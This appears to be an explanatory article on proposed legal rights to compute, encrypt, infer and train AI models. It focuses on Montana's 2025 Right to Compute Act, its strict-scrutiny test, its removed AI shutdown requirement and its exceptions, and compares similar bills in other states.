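# Individual rights to compute, encrypt, infer and train, and the concentration of AI capability

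## The four rights and where the demands came from

Various campaigners, legislators and technologists want the law to protect four rights. Roughly, the right to compute covers owning and using computers, the right to encrypt covers scrambling data so that others cannot read it, the right to infer covers running artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the right to train covers making or altering such models. Supporters argue that without this protection a few companies and governments will end up controlling the strongest AI. Critics answer that the protection would interfere with safety rules and privacy law. The four rights have mostly separate histories and advocates, and no well-known charter lists them all. Only the right to compute has its own statute so far, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* of 2025.

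### One archive, four rights

Suppose a local historian has spent thirty years collecting letters, parish records and taped interviews, some of which people gave her in confidence. She wants to search the whole collection by asking questions in plain English, without anyone else reading it.

She exercises the right to compute when she buys a computer with a good graphics card and copies everything on to it. "Compute" means either computing hardware or an amount of calculation. Amounts of calculation are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

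Then she encrypts the disk and the backup at her sister's house. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The full right to encrypt means that she may use any method she likes, and that nobody may force her to surrender the key or to use software with a hidden way in.

Next she downloads a language model. The model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers. Its developer trained it by running a great deal of text through it and adjusting the weights whenever its prediction of the next word was off. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer, and a model is called open-weight if the public may download its weights. Running a model is called inference. The model takes in a question and produces an answer, and its weights don't change. The right to infer is the freedom to run a model in this way.

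The model makes mistakes with dialect and with the abbreviations of a parish clerk from 1840. She needs the right to train so that she can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case her own transcripts.

By a common rule of thumb, a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP to process one token (a word or a piece of one) during inference, and about 6N FLOP per token during training. If her model has 8 billion weights and her archive runs to 10 million tokens, one pass of fine-tuning takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7, or roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. A card that sustains 10^13 FLOP/s would take about thirteen hours, though she is more likely to be limited by the card's memory than by its speed. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which extra legal duties begin, at 10^25 FLOP, which is about twenty million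 times what her project needs.

She could have avoided most of this trouble by pasting the letters into a commercial chatbot. *AI for Individual Rights*, a guide from the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which supports dissidents under authoritarian governments, explains the privacy she would give up. A hosted service sends her text to the company's servers, where the company may store it and governments may demand it. A proxy service mixes her questions with those of other users before passing them on, which makes it hard to tell who asked. It gives less protection to an archive full of names, since the company still receives the text. Some services run open-weight models in a sealed environment and encrypt the exchange so that even the provider cannot read it. A model on her own machine, disconnected from the internet, is the most private option, but HRF concedes that home devices cannot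 run anything as capable as the best hosted models.

The example also shows that the rights depend on one another. Encryption protects the letters on the disk, but a model has to read them in plain text, so where the model runs matters as much as how well she encrypted the disk. A right to own the computer would help her little if the law forbade her to possess the model's weights.

### Whom a right binds, and how tightly

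A negative right forbids others to stop a person from doing something. The historian has one if the state may not ban her from buying her graphics card. A positive right obliges someone to supply a thing, such as an hour a week at a public computing centre. Nearly every proposal for a right to compute is negative, although the rhetoric around it often suggests a positive right. The company that launched a campaign under that name spoke of every individual having "the means to harness technology", according to Electronic Specifier's *Haltia.AI advocates for the 'Right to Compute'*, but a ban on government interference would not supply anyone with a computer.

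It also matters who has to respect the right. *Right to Compute Explained*, which Barkley and Chinault wrote for the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, argues for the right using only examples in which a government infringes it. In one, a family learns that its home server needs official approval, and in another, a startup has to wait for a licence because its product uses advanced AI. A right of this kind would not help the historian if her chatbot provider closed her account or her phone's maker blocked the app in which she runs a model. She would need a claim against the company under contract, consumer or competition law, or under a new statute written for the purpose.

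The family with the home server is hypothetical. Barkley and Chinault cite SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill, as a step in that direction, but grant that its compute thresholds were aimed only at the largest developers. They worry about the precedent, because a state that may demand permission above one level of compute can later lower that level. How persuasive this is depends on how much one trusts legislatures to leave thresholds where they are.

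How strong a reason the government needs for a restriction depends on which test an American court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the restriction must serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a rule that is not substantially more burdensome than necessary. Ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

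If a state banned powerful computers from private homes to spare the electricity grid, the ban would almost certainly survive the easiest test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have an important interest but would also have to show that the ban didn't restrict much more than necessary, which it might manage. Under strict scrutiny, a judge would ask why the state didn't limit power draw at peak hours instead, and the ban would probably fall.

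Most of the legislative effort aims to move computing from the bottom of this ladder to the top. The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) drafted for state lawmakers to adopt, requires any restriction on the lawful use of "computational resources" to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Those resources include hardware, software, algorithms, machine learning and cryptography. Read generously, the bill covers all four of the historian's steps, which makes it the nearest thing to a common text for the four rights. However, its protection for using cryptography does not clearly include a right to refuse to hand over a key.

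### From a podcast to a petition

One early source of the demand is Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase who had also been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2022 he gave a roughly eight-hour interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (episode 331). According to one listener's notes, about seven and a half hours in he listed a digital bill of rights: the rights to encrypt, to compute, to repair and to portability (taking one's data from one service to another). The show's chapter list has no heading for it and places that part of the conversation under "Advice for young people", so it was probably an aside.

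Srinivasan's list includes only two of the four rights discussed here. It omits inference and training, which is unsurprising because the conversation came out before ChatGPT. It also includes repair and portability, which are mostly claims against companies, such as a manufacturer that seals its devices or an email provider that makes leaving difficult. The American bills on a right to compute took up the part of this agenda that binds governments.

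The supposed threat changed in March 2023, when thousands of people, including many AI experts, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. Villasenor (2023) discussed the letter in a Scientific American essay, *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, and asked whether a government cap on the size of AI models would restrict expression enough to trigger First Amendment protection. He gave the arguments on both sides and left the question open.

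Stephen Cobb was more certain. He published an essay called "The Right to Compute" in October 2023. A few months later Haltia.AI, a maker of personal AI software, announced a #RightToCompute campaign. The company's lead AI ethicist at the time was a Steve Cobb, surely the same man. Electronic Specifier reported that the campaign called using a computer for any purpose a fundamental human right, and drew partly on a techno-optimist manifesto by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Srinivasan's former firm. The company said it also hoped to "streamline product development" while regulation was in flux, though Cobb said he wanted a discussion "without commercial overtones". The campaign was largely concerned with restrictions on AI developers. The company's commercial motive is a reason to note that focus, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

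On 22 January 2025 the *Petition for Congress and all State Legislatures* asked for a constitutional amendment under which the people could "freely acquire, keep, access, use, and employ computation resources", a right that "shall not be infringed". The wording follows the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, and is much broader than ALEC's. It does not limit the right to lawful purposes or make an exception for a compelling interest, so courts would have to create exceptions themselves. The campaigners objected in particular to an executive order of President Biden's, which his successor had just rescinded, and to the European AI Act, because both tied legal duties to amounts of compute that officials could change without a new vote of the legislature. They also complained of limits on encryption in Singapore, China, India and Russia, where, they wrote, the right to compute is "intertwined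 with the right to privacy".

The petition is weak evidence of popular demand. A counter on its page, apparently for signatures, showed 23 at the end of May 2026. The idea spread through state legislators and policy institutes, and the Frontier Institute, a local think tank, did more to bring about the Montana act than any mass movement did.

The Human Rights Foundation approached the subject differently, through a programme that funds research into how authoritarian states use AI for surveillance, censorship, propaganda and predictive policing, and that helps dissidents with open-source tools, grants and hackathons. Alex Gladstein, the foundation's chief strategy officer, discussed rights in general on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Alex Gladstein*), where he treated negative rights as the base on which societies build entitlements. The programme is broadly consistent with that view, since it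 gives activists practical, charitable help without claiming that any state owes them a model.

### Is a computer like a printing press?

The campaign's central argument compares compute to the printing press. The *Petition for Congress and all State Legislatures* states, "As the press amplifies speech, so compute augments thought". It argues that freedom of thought underlies every other freedom, so a government that rations compute is rationing thought. On this view, protecting speech but not the machines that carry it would be like protecting only the unaided voice. Barkley and Chinault make a more modest comparison, treating the press as the first in a line of tools, ending with the personal computer, that Americans could own and experiment with before asking anyone's permission.

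The likeness is real in one respect. Governments that wanted to control ideas have often restricted the equipment. England licensed its printers in the seventeenth century, and Soviet authorities locked up photocopiers. A government can silence people by limiting who may own a machine, without mentioning any opinion. The historian's computer, which holds her notes and half-formed questions, is a good example of such a machine.

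But a language model, unlike a press, produces sentences that nobody wrote. The law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI's answer is therefore not the developer's speech, and is no more the asker's speech than another person's answer would be. He thinks the law should treat models as aids to speech, like loudspeakers, which get some protection, but less than speech itself. Corbin Barthold argues the opposite in a paper for a technology policy group, summarised in TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*. He says the outputs are information, and the public has a right to receive information and judge it for itself. This preserves much of the analogy with the press, because the argument depends on the reader and doesn't need an author. It doesn't cover computing whose output nobody reads. Villasenor's example is the driverless car, whose calculations steer a vehicle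 without expressing anything.

The step from speech to thought is weaker. Human-rights law can protect inner thought absolutely partly because a thought on its own does nothing to anyone else. States may limit what people do in acting on their beliefs. Using a model to search old letters is close to thinking. But once its owner connects the same model to an email account and tells it to write to ten thousand strangers, it is acting in the world, and an absolute freedom to use it that way would be very hard to defend. The campaigners also overstate their legal support when they write that the United Nations declared the internet a fundamental human right in 2016. The Human Rights Council's resolution of that year was non-binding. It condemned governments for deliberately cutting off access and affirmed that people's offline rights also apply online.

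The owner of a small press could print a pamphlet as readable as any from a large one. HRF acknowledges that people who run AI on a home computer get a weaker model than the big AI companies' customers do, though it says the gap is closing quickly. The freedom to own the machine is worth having in both cases, but it gives computer owners less equality with the powerful than it gave printers.

### Who supports the demands

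Free-market policy institutes do most of the legislative work, and they want less regulation and more investment. In *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, the Mackinac Center in Michigan presents the idea as a "more balanced alternative" to Californian AI policy and promises a competitive advantage to states that adopt it. The James Madison Institute in Florida writes about projects, jobs and grid upgrades in *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. In March 2026, ALEC included its model bill among seven proposals in a toolkit for state lawmakers and warned that broad licensing or risk-based compliance duties could slow software development (Broadband Breakfast, *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit*, 2026). The advocates form a fairly small circle. When the legal podcast *Scaling Laws* covered the Montana act (Frazier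 and Cotton, 2026), the guest was the Frontier Institute's founder and the host was a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute.

Cryptocurrency and open-source advocates care more about who holds power over the technology. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, Srinivasan hoped for a "polytheistic" future of many rival AI systems instead of a single dominant one. He dismissed his opponents by saying, "What they care about is AI control."

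Digital-rights groups agree with each camp on some bills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes a Californian bill that would make AI developers identify and disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. Mullin (2026), in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, calls compliance practically impossible. In the version that ran on the technology blog Techdirt (Masnick and Mullin, *ab 412*), he adds that the bill would lock in the power of the largest AI companies. This argument is about competition and fair use of published works, so someone could accept it and still favour strict rules in other areas, such as police use of AI.

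These allies would soon disagree over a law that forced phone makers to let owners run any software they liked. A supporter of Srinivasan's list would welcome it, while a free-market institute might well see it as another mandate on business. They also differ on who should have compute. HRF wants individuals to have more computing power but some governments to have less, and in September 2026 it warned its readers that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, was bidding to expand Egypt's AI capacity and so give a dictatorship stronger tools.

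## How Montana's Right to Compute Act works

The Montana act sets how strong a reason state and local governments need before they restrict computing. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, introduced it as Senate Bill 212 (SB 212) in January 2025. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), two years earlier he had won passage of the country's first "right to mine" law, which protects people who run computers to earn cryptocurrency.

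*2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) reports that the Senate passed SB 212 by 50 to 0. The final House vote was 61 to 38, with all 58 Republicans but only three Democrats in favour. The Mackinac Center credits the law with "strong bipartisan support", which fits the Senate vote much better than the House vote. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on 16 April 2025, and it took effect immediately.

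### The right and the test

Article II of Montana's constitution protects property in section 3 and free expression in section 7. The Act's enrolled text, the final version that both chambers passed, starts with a finding that these protections "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computational resources.

Judges decide what Montana's constitution protects. The legislature cannot amend the constitution by making a finding about it, and judges may give the finding some weight or none. Unless they adopt the finding, the right to compute in Montana has only the force of an ordinary statute.

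The Act's main rule is in section 3 of the bill, now Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025). Any government restriction on people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is the strict scrutiny test, though the section doesn't name it. The word "demonstrably" also suggests that a county would need evidence to justify a restriction, not just a plausible worry.

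The rule describes restrictions on computing with an ambiguous clause, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A computer owner would read this as declaring that every such restriction infringes those rights. A city's lawyer could read it as a condition, so that the test applies only to restrictions that do infringe them. The commas around the clause support the owner's reading, as does the finding, which applies the same test to "any restrictions" without the clause.

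The Act defines "computational resources" broadly, to include any tool, technology, system or infrastructure, digital or analogue, that helps anyone to compute, store, send or use information. Read literally, this covers physical storage such as a filing cabinet. The definition lists sensors, networks, cryptography and machine learning among its examples.

The act is so broad that a school district would apparently have to justify banning phones in class under the strictest test in American law, because a district is a political subdivision of the state and a phone is a computational resource. The ban might well pass, but a court that heard many such cases would be tempted to soften the test or to decide that minor rules don't "restrict" computing at all. Either move would also weaken the protection for people like the historian.

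Several other phrases limit the right. Under Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025), a law, ordinance, rule, permit, condition or administrative practice, among other things, is a "government action" only if it restricts the "common or intended use" of the resources by their owner or the owner's invitees. A "government entity" means the state, its counties, cities, towns and other subdivisions, and their departments, so the Act does not bind federal agencies or private companies.

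The right also covers only "lawful purposes". The sensible reading is that a purpose qualifies if it would be lawful without the disputed rule. A literal reading could cancel the whole Act, because a county could remove home servers from protection just by banning them, and no court is likely to accept that. Fraud and extortion are crimes on other grounds, so the Act doesn't help someone who commits them with a computer.

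### What counts as a compelling interest

The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

- making sure that a critical infrastructure facility under AI control develops a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) or other harmful synthetic content
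- preventing or ending common-law nuisances that physical data-centre infrastructure creates

The list is not exhaustive, so a government may argue for other interests. If it relies on a listed interest, it presumably does not have to argue that its aim is important enough, but it would still have to show that the rule was necessary and narrow.

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) was stricter on governments when it was introduced, accepting only compelling interests "in public health or safety". The Montana Legislature's second version kept those words, but the enrolled text omits them. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, shows no House amendment, so senators probably removed them on the floor. The change makes it easier for governments to justify rules against secret tracking or unfair lending, which protect the public but would be hard to describe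 as health or safety measures.

Some supporters still use the old wording. The Mackinac Center quoted it in March 2026 as though it were law. In *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*, a report by the television station KPAX, Frontier Institute president Kendall Cotton says that restrictions must serve a compelling interest "in protecting health and safety". Both descriptions make the Act sound stricter than it is.

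Legislators also deleted the word "fee" from the Act's list of government actions. A county that wanted to charge a data centre for wear on its roads could cite the deletion as evidence that legislators didn't intend the Act to cover fees. The argument isn't conclusive, because a county usually needs an ordinance to impose a fee, and ordinances are still on the list.

### Exceptions and enforcement

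The Act does not change intellectual property law. An author who could sue someone for training a model on her novel before April 2025 can still do so. The Act also provides that it does not preempt federal law, which no state law can do. Federal export controls on chips still apply in Montana, and so would a federal licence for training large models if Congress created one.

The Act sets no penalty for a government that breaks the rule and gives people no express right to sue. Zhukova (2025), in *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute*, criticises the lack of penalties and of an oversight body, and expects drawn-out litigation as a result. The criticism is fair, though a right against the government can work without either. People can ask a court in an ordinary lawsuit to declare an ordinance invalid, or raise the Act in their defence when a county tries to fine them. The bigger gap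 is that the Act doesn't provide for damages or legal costs, so a person of modest means would need someone else to fund the case.

A clause near the end of the bill seems to offer more, because it placed the Act in Title 2, chapter 10 of the state code and made the rest of that chapter apply to it. The code's index gives the chapter's subject as "State agency actions affecting private property". Before 2025 the chapter contained the Private Property Assessment Act of 1995. The Montana Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines* (2011) explain that the 1995 law gives state agencies an orderly way to check whether a planned action would take or damage private property in the constitutional sense.

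The older law does have an enforcement mechanism. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Impact Assessment* (2026), an agency must complete an assessment before it takes such an action, unless there is an immediate threat to public health or safety. If the agency skips the assessment, Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-112. Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025) lets the affected owner sue to have the action declared invalid, and the court must award attorney fees to an owner who wins.

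Computer owners could hardly ever use this cross-reference. Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-103. Definitions* (2025) limits "private property" to real property, which means land, buildings and water rights, and limits "state agency" to the executive branch of state government. These definitions exclude the historian's graphics card and actions by a city council. The state's action must also concern land, water or another environmental matter. A data-centre developer might qualify if a state permit condition made its land worthless, but it could have sued on that basis before the Right to Compute Act existed. A lawyer could argue that the legislature must have meant the cross-reference to add something, but it is hard to see what.

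### Whether a later legislature can override it

The Act's definitions include laws that the state enacts, so as written it restrains the legislature too. But one legislature generally cannot bind the next by ordinary statute. Legislators may repeal the Act, and if a later law conflicts with it, a court will normally apply the later and more specific one. A future statute would have to pass the compelling-interest test only if judges agreed that the constitution itself protects computing.

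This makes the Act much stronger against a county commission than against the legislature that wrote it. In *Montana should be first to ban data centers*, state senator Ellie Boldman (2026) says her first bill request for the 2027 session is a statewide ban on large data centres. She presumably voted for the Right to Compute Act in 2025, since all 50 senators did. If her ban passed, data-centre companies could not rely on the Act alone to challenge it. They would have to persuade a court that the constitutional finding was correct.

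Other bills could change the Act's effect without repealing it. Two months before the session, a county official had counted 50 requests for bills on data centres (Kidston, *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations*).

### The shutdown requirement and what replaced it

Zolnikov's original bill required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure, even in part, to be able to switch off the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The operator also had to keep a plan for running the facility without the AI, test the plan, and review it every year.

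A committee amendment, requested by Zolnikov himself, struck out all of this. The Senate's energy and technology committee approved the amended bill by 13 votes to 0 on 25 February 2025. The replacement is now Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). It requires the deployer (whoever uses the AI system) to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system".

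The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The Act also names "ISO/IEC 4200", almost certainly a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. A plan the operator has already prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act sets no deadline, so a water company could put an AI in charge of its pumps and write the policy months later. The Act also doesn't require the operator to show the policy to anyone, test it or follow it.

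Few systems fall under even this duty, because the facility has to be on the list in Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025), which legislators originally wrote for a trespass law. The list's 22 categories include refineries, power stations, water treatment plants, dams and prisons, but not hospitals or data centres.

The AI system must also be "critical", meaning that it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. MultiState points out that the Act doesn't define "consequential decision". Colorado's AI law of 2024, which has a similar list of excluded technologies, used the phrase for decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. Under that definition, an AI that opens the gates of a dam might not be critical. A Montana court would probably reject this reading because the duty would then apply to almost nothing, but the Act's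 wording leaves room for the argument.

The exclusions are also broad. They cover narrow procedural tasks, spam filters, spreadsheets, and chatbots whose acceptable use policies prohibit users from generating unlawful content.

Some descriptions of the Act still include the shutdown rule. The Mackinac Center said in March 2026 that the law requires "a shutdown mechanism allowing reversion to human control" and an annual risk review. Neither requirement is in the enrolled text. Zhukova had made both mistakes the previous November, and used the supposed duty to show how hard the Act would be to enforce. The confusion is understandable because the bill's official short title, as LegiScan displays it, still refers to "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". The error matters because the Mackinac Center offers the shutdown mechanism as evidence that the law balances innovation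 with safety, when all that remains of it is a duty to write a policy.

The amendment also changed the infrastructure example in the list of compelling interests, from ensuring that operators could shut the AI down to ensuring that they develop a policy. A state agency that wanted to require an off switch at a dam could still call flood safety a compelling interest, and would probably win, but its opponents would argue that the legislature had considered an off switch and chosen a milder requirement.

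### The test applied to five cases

No court had ruled on the test by mid-November 2026, as far as press reports show, so what follows is prediction from the text.

Suppose a county requires a permit for any home server that draws more than two kilowatts. Permits are on the Act's list of government actions, and this one clearly restricts ordinary use. The county would probably cite fire safety, which a judge would likely accept as a compelling interest even though it isn't one of the Act's four examples. But the county would probably still lose, because it would have trouble explaining why a server needs its own permit when an electric oven can draw more power and the general wiring rules already apply to both.

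Cryptocurrency miners have a simpler protection. Montana Code Annotated's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets* (2025) forbids local governments from preventing mining at a private residence, subject to an exception. Someone who runs a language model at home has to win an argument about narrow tailoring to get similar protection.

How the Act would treat a state duty to report on large models is less clear. Montana might require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to send the state the results of its safety tests. If the report is due after training, the developer has already used its computers as it intended, and the duty arguably restricts nothing. If the developer must file before it may start training, the duty looks like a "condition" and the test applies. The state would then have some support from the Act's preamble, which acknowledges that industry leaders fear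 "a high risk to public health and safety" from some uses of powerful computing. Reporting is also one of the mildest forms of regulation. A state agency imposing the duty by rule would have to satisfy the test, but the legislature could avoid it by passing a new statute.

With deepfakes, the outcome depends on whether the government targets the software or the person who misuses it. The Act's listed interest concerns people who distribute harmful fakes with "actual knowledge" of what they are. A city ordinance against knowingly circulating fake sexual images of a classmate would fit it closely. An ordinance against possessing any program that can swap faces would also apply to film editors and satirists, and would very likely fail. A ban on an app made only to undress people in photographs falls between these two. The city could argue that the app has no lawful use worth protecting and that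 acting against individual distributors comes too late for the victims. That argument might succeed, but the city would need evidence.

The Act gives a customer no claim against a cloud company that closes her account, because the company isn't a government entity. The Act might even hurt her. If Missoula passed an ordinance requiring cloud companies to give a month's notice before closing accounts, it would restrict how a company uses its own computers, and the company could invoke the right to compute against the ordinance. If a state official ordered the company to close her account, however, that would be a government action, and the customer could argue that she was the company's "invitee".

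A cryptocurrency mine ran at the old Bonner Mill in Missoula County from 2017 to 2020, and Flathead Beacon's *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) traces the county's 2021 rules to the mine's noise and energy use. A night-time decibel limit at the nearest house should survive the test. Preventing nuisances is a listed interest, so the county can act before one occurs, and the operator can comply by fitting quieter fans. A common-law nuisance is roughly an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land. A ban on all data centres because some are noisy would be much harder to defend.

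### What the Act is doing in Montana

Local officials are already working around the Act. In July 2026 Missoula County paused new and expanding data centres for up to a year while it rewrote its rules. An official quoted by Kidston says the county's lawyers have since advised that the Act "likely makes an outright local ban untenable", but the county believes it can still regulate noise, backup power, water use and location. A residents' group has drafted more than 70 pages of proposed zoning rules. KPAX's *Missoula community members craft proposed data center zoning regulations* reports that the drafters concentrated on physical infrastructure and documented off-site effects to satisfy the narrow-tailoring requirement.

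The county's study identified 13 kinds of impact, including climate change and harm to wildlife, and many of these are not nuisances in the usual sense. But the county could point to the section of Montana's constitution that the Act cites for property rights. That section also guarantees a clean and healthful environment, which the state's Supreme Court treats as a fundamental right. It would be odd for a judge to deny that protecting a fundamental right is a compelling interest, though the county would still have to show that its rules were narrow.

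In Yellowstone County, where a developer has proposed a 5,000-acre data centre, the Act has had an effect only by making officials unsure of their powers. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the commission's chair told Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*. Opponents also face a legal problem separate from the Act. They wanted a local law requiring two-thirds of voters to approve any data centre, but Drew reports in *Montana counties take different approaches to data center regulation* that the county's lawyers doubted the plan because of a Montana Supreme Court decision about wind farms and citizens' initiatives.

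The first court ruling on the Act may come from a dispute over a much smaller site. In October 2026 the Missoula City Council broadened its zoning definition of a data centre, closing what city staff called a "loophole". CubCloud AI, a local company, sued the following month with help from the Frontier Institute. Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026) describes a firm of 18 employees with an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial area near the airport. The firm complies with the new zoning but wants to build a separate building for more computers, which it claims would cause no noise, smell or other nuisance. Its lawyers come from the Goldwater Institute, a free-market group in Arizona, and the plaintiffs hope to set a precedent for other states to see.

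The city says the Act doesn't let data-centre companies "locate wherever they please". Zolnikov's earlier mining law gives this some support, because it expressly forbids local governments to keep mining businesses out of industrial zones. The legislature evidently knew how to guarantee a location, and the Right to Compute Act contains no such guarantee. CubCloud can reply that a zoning ordinance is still an ordinance, and that a near-total ban is not narrowly tailored to nuisance if it also covers a building that causes none. On the text alone, the company seems to have the stronger argument. But the judge may never reach the question, because the city could argue that a company already in compliance has not yet been harmed.

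Even a victory for CubCloud might not help the largest developers much. MTPR's *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026) reports that CubCloud's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, agrees big data centres need strict regulation but wants the ordinance to treat local and smaller businesses differently. The city could probably satisfy him by exempting small sites, and the exemption would also make the ordinance easier to defend against a company that wanted to build on 5,000 acres.

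## What other state legislatures did with the idea

Montana still appeared to have the only right-to-compute statute at the end of November 2026. Barkley and Chinault listed no others when they surveyed the states that spring. Legislators in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina had introduced similar bills, but none had become law. The bills borrow heavily from Montana's text, but their drafters changed who must respect the right and which reasons a government may give for restricting it.

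### The bills side by side

ALEC's model act copies most of Montana's wording and leaves blanks for the state's name and the relevant articles of its constitution. The New Hampshire General Court's HB 1124, *Relative to the right to compute* (2026), fills in the blanks and adds wording of its own. The Ohio General Assembly's HB 392, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, is a looser adaptation.

| | ALEC model | New Hampshire HB 1124 | Ohio HB 392 (June 2026 text) |
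|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Owning and using computational resources for lawful purposes | The same, plus property, free expression and privacy "regarding such resources" | Lawful use, development, deployment or possession of a computational resource |
| Whom it binds | State and local government, including the legislature | The same | Local governments and state agencies, but not the legislature |
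| Listed interest in nuisances | Preventing or ending common-law nuisances from data centres | The same | Remedying public nuisances from computing infrastructure |
| Duty on operators of AI-controlled infrastructure | None | None | Implement a risk management policy |
| What it leaves alone | Intellectual property and federal law | The same | Intellectual property |

The model act drops the one duty that Montana imposes on people who use AI to control infrastructure, which is to write a risk policy. It lists such a requirement only as a compelling interest, so officials could impose it on a dam's operator, but the act itself would not.

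HB 1124 draws on the express right to privacy in New Hampshire's constitution. Suppose the state required every AI program on a home computer to send officials a log of the owner's questions. The historian could still run her model, so a state lawyer might argue that the rule restricted nothing. Under HB 1124, the historian could answer that the rule infringed her privacy, and the state would then need a compelling reason for it. The bill also avoids the ambiguity in Montana's main rule by applying the test to any restriction on lawful computing "or" any other infringement of the three rights.

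Ohio's list of protected activities fits the four rights better than Montana's does. "Possession" would cover the historian's downloaded weights and "development" would cover her fine-tuning. But HB 392 explicitly leaves the General Assembly free to restrict either. It is clearer about this limit than the ALEC text, which is written as though it binds the legislature too. Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) praises the bill for making a state legislature weigh the burdens of proposed laws, but the bill would not require this. If the General Assembly required a licence to train large models, HB 392 would be no defence.

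The Ohio bill also gives regulators more room to act on deepfakes. Unlike in the Montana and ALEC texts, the interest it lists doesn't depend on what the distributor knew. Reason objected that this could allow rules punishing an AI company for what a user did with its model. The bill also repeats an apparent misprint, "4200", from the Montana text.

South Carolina's H. 4657 seems to draw on both the ALEC and Montana texts. It opens with the same claim as ALEC's model about machine learning and economic growth, and its title refers to risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure, like Montana's. Three representatives sponsored it, and the Palmetto Promise Institute, a free-market group, campaigned for it. The last action listed on BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, is the bill's referral to a House committee on 13 January 2026. The two-year session has since ended.

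### New Hampshire

In New Hampshire, Republican representative Keith Ammon first tried to amend the state constitution. His proposal, CACR 6, provided that individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025). The national petition for a constitutional amendment used the same closing words two weeks later. The House Judiciary Committee held the proposal for most of 2025, then voted 17 to 0 against it in November. The full House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026.

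The docket lists no reason for either vote. The proposal's form may have been part of the difficulty. An amendment needs approval from three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of the voters, and the absolute wording raised the same problem as the petition's. Ammon had filed HB 1124, an ordinary bill with exceptions, within three weeks of the committee's vote.

That bill did much better at first. The House commerce committee backed it 15 to 0, and the House passed it by voice vote on 11 March. In an email quoted in Business NH Magazine's *'Right to compute' bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*, Ammon argued that logic gates (the basic switching circuits of a computer) deserve the same protection as the letters of the alphabet. The comparison overstates how much the First Amendment protects letters, because courts often judge rules on contracts and advertising by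 a less demanding test than their strictest one.

The Senate Judiciary Committee recommended interim study by 5 votes to 0, and the Senate agreed on 14 May. Near the end of a legislative term, interim study usually kills a bill without a vote against its aims. The docket again gives no reason. NH Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 96 submissions against the bill and 11 in favour, but people choose whether to write in, and the House had passed the bill anyway. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter from ALEC's lobbying affiliate, told senators that the House had approved the bill unanimously. But the House had passed it on the consent calendar, a bundle of bills that members expect to be uncontroversial, so there is no record of individual votes.

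Data centres are one plausible explanation for the Senate's caution. On the day the House passed HB 1124, it killed HB 1265, a one-year ban on building them. Developers then proposed a data centre in Nottingham, but the plan collapsed in May after public opposition. Senators shelved the right to compute the same month. The timing suggests a connection, but no senator is on record as making it.

### Ohio

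Representatives Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou introduced HB 392 in July 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* lists the witnesses at its committee hearings. Apart from the two sponsors, six supported the bill, one opposed it and three registered as interested parties. The supporters came from policy institutes, campaign groups and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce. No start-up or data-centre company sent a witness. The opponent came from the Alliance for the Great Lakes, and the Mackinac Center reported that the opposing testimony concerned data centres' use of water and did not dispute the bill's main idea.

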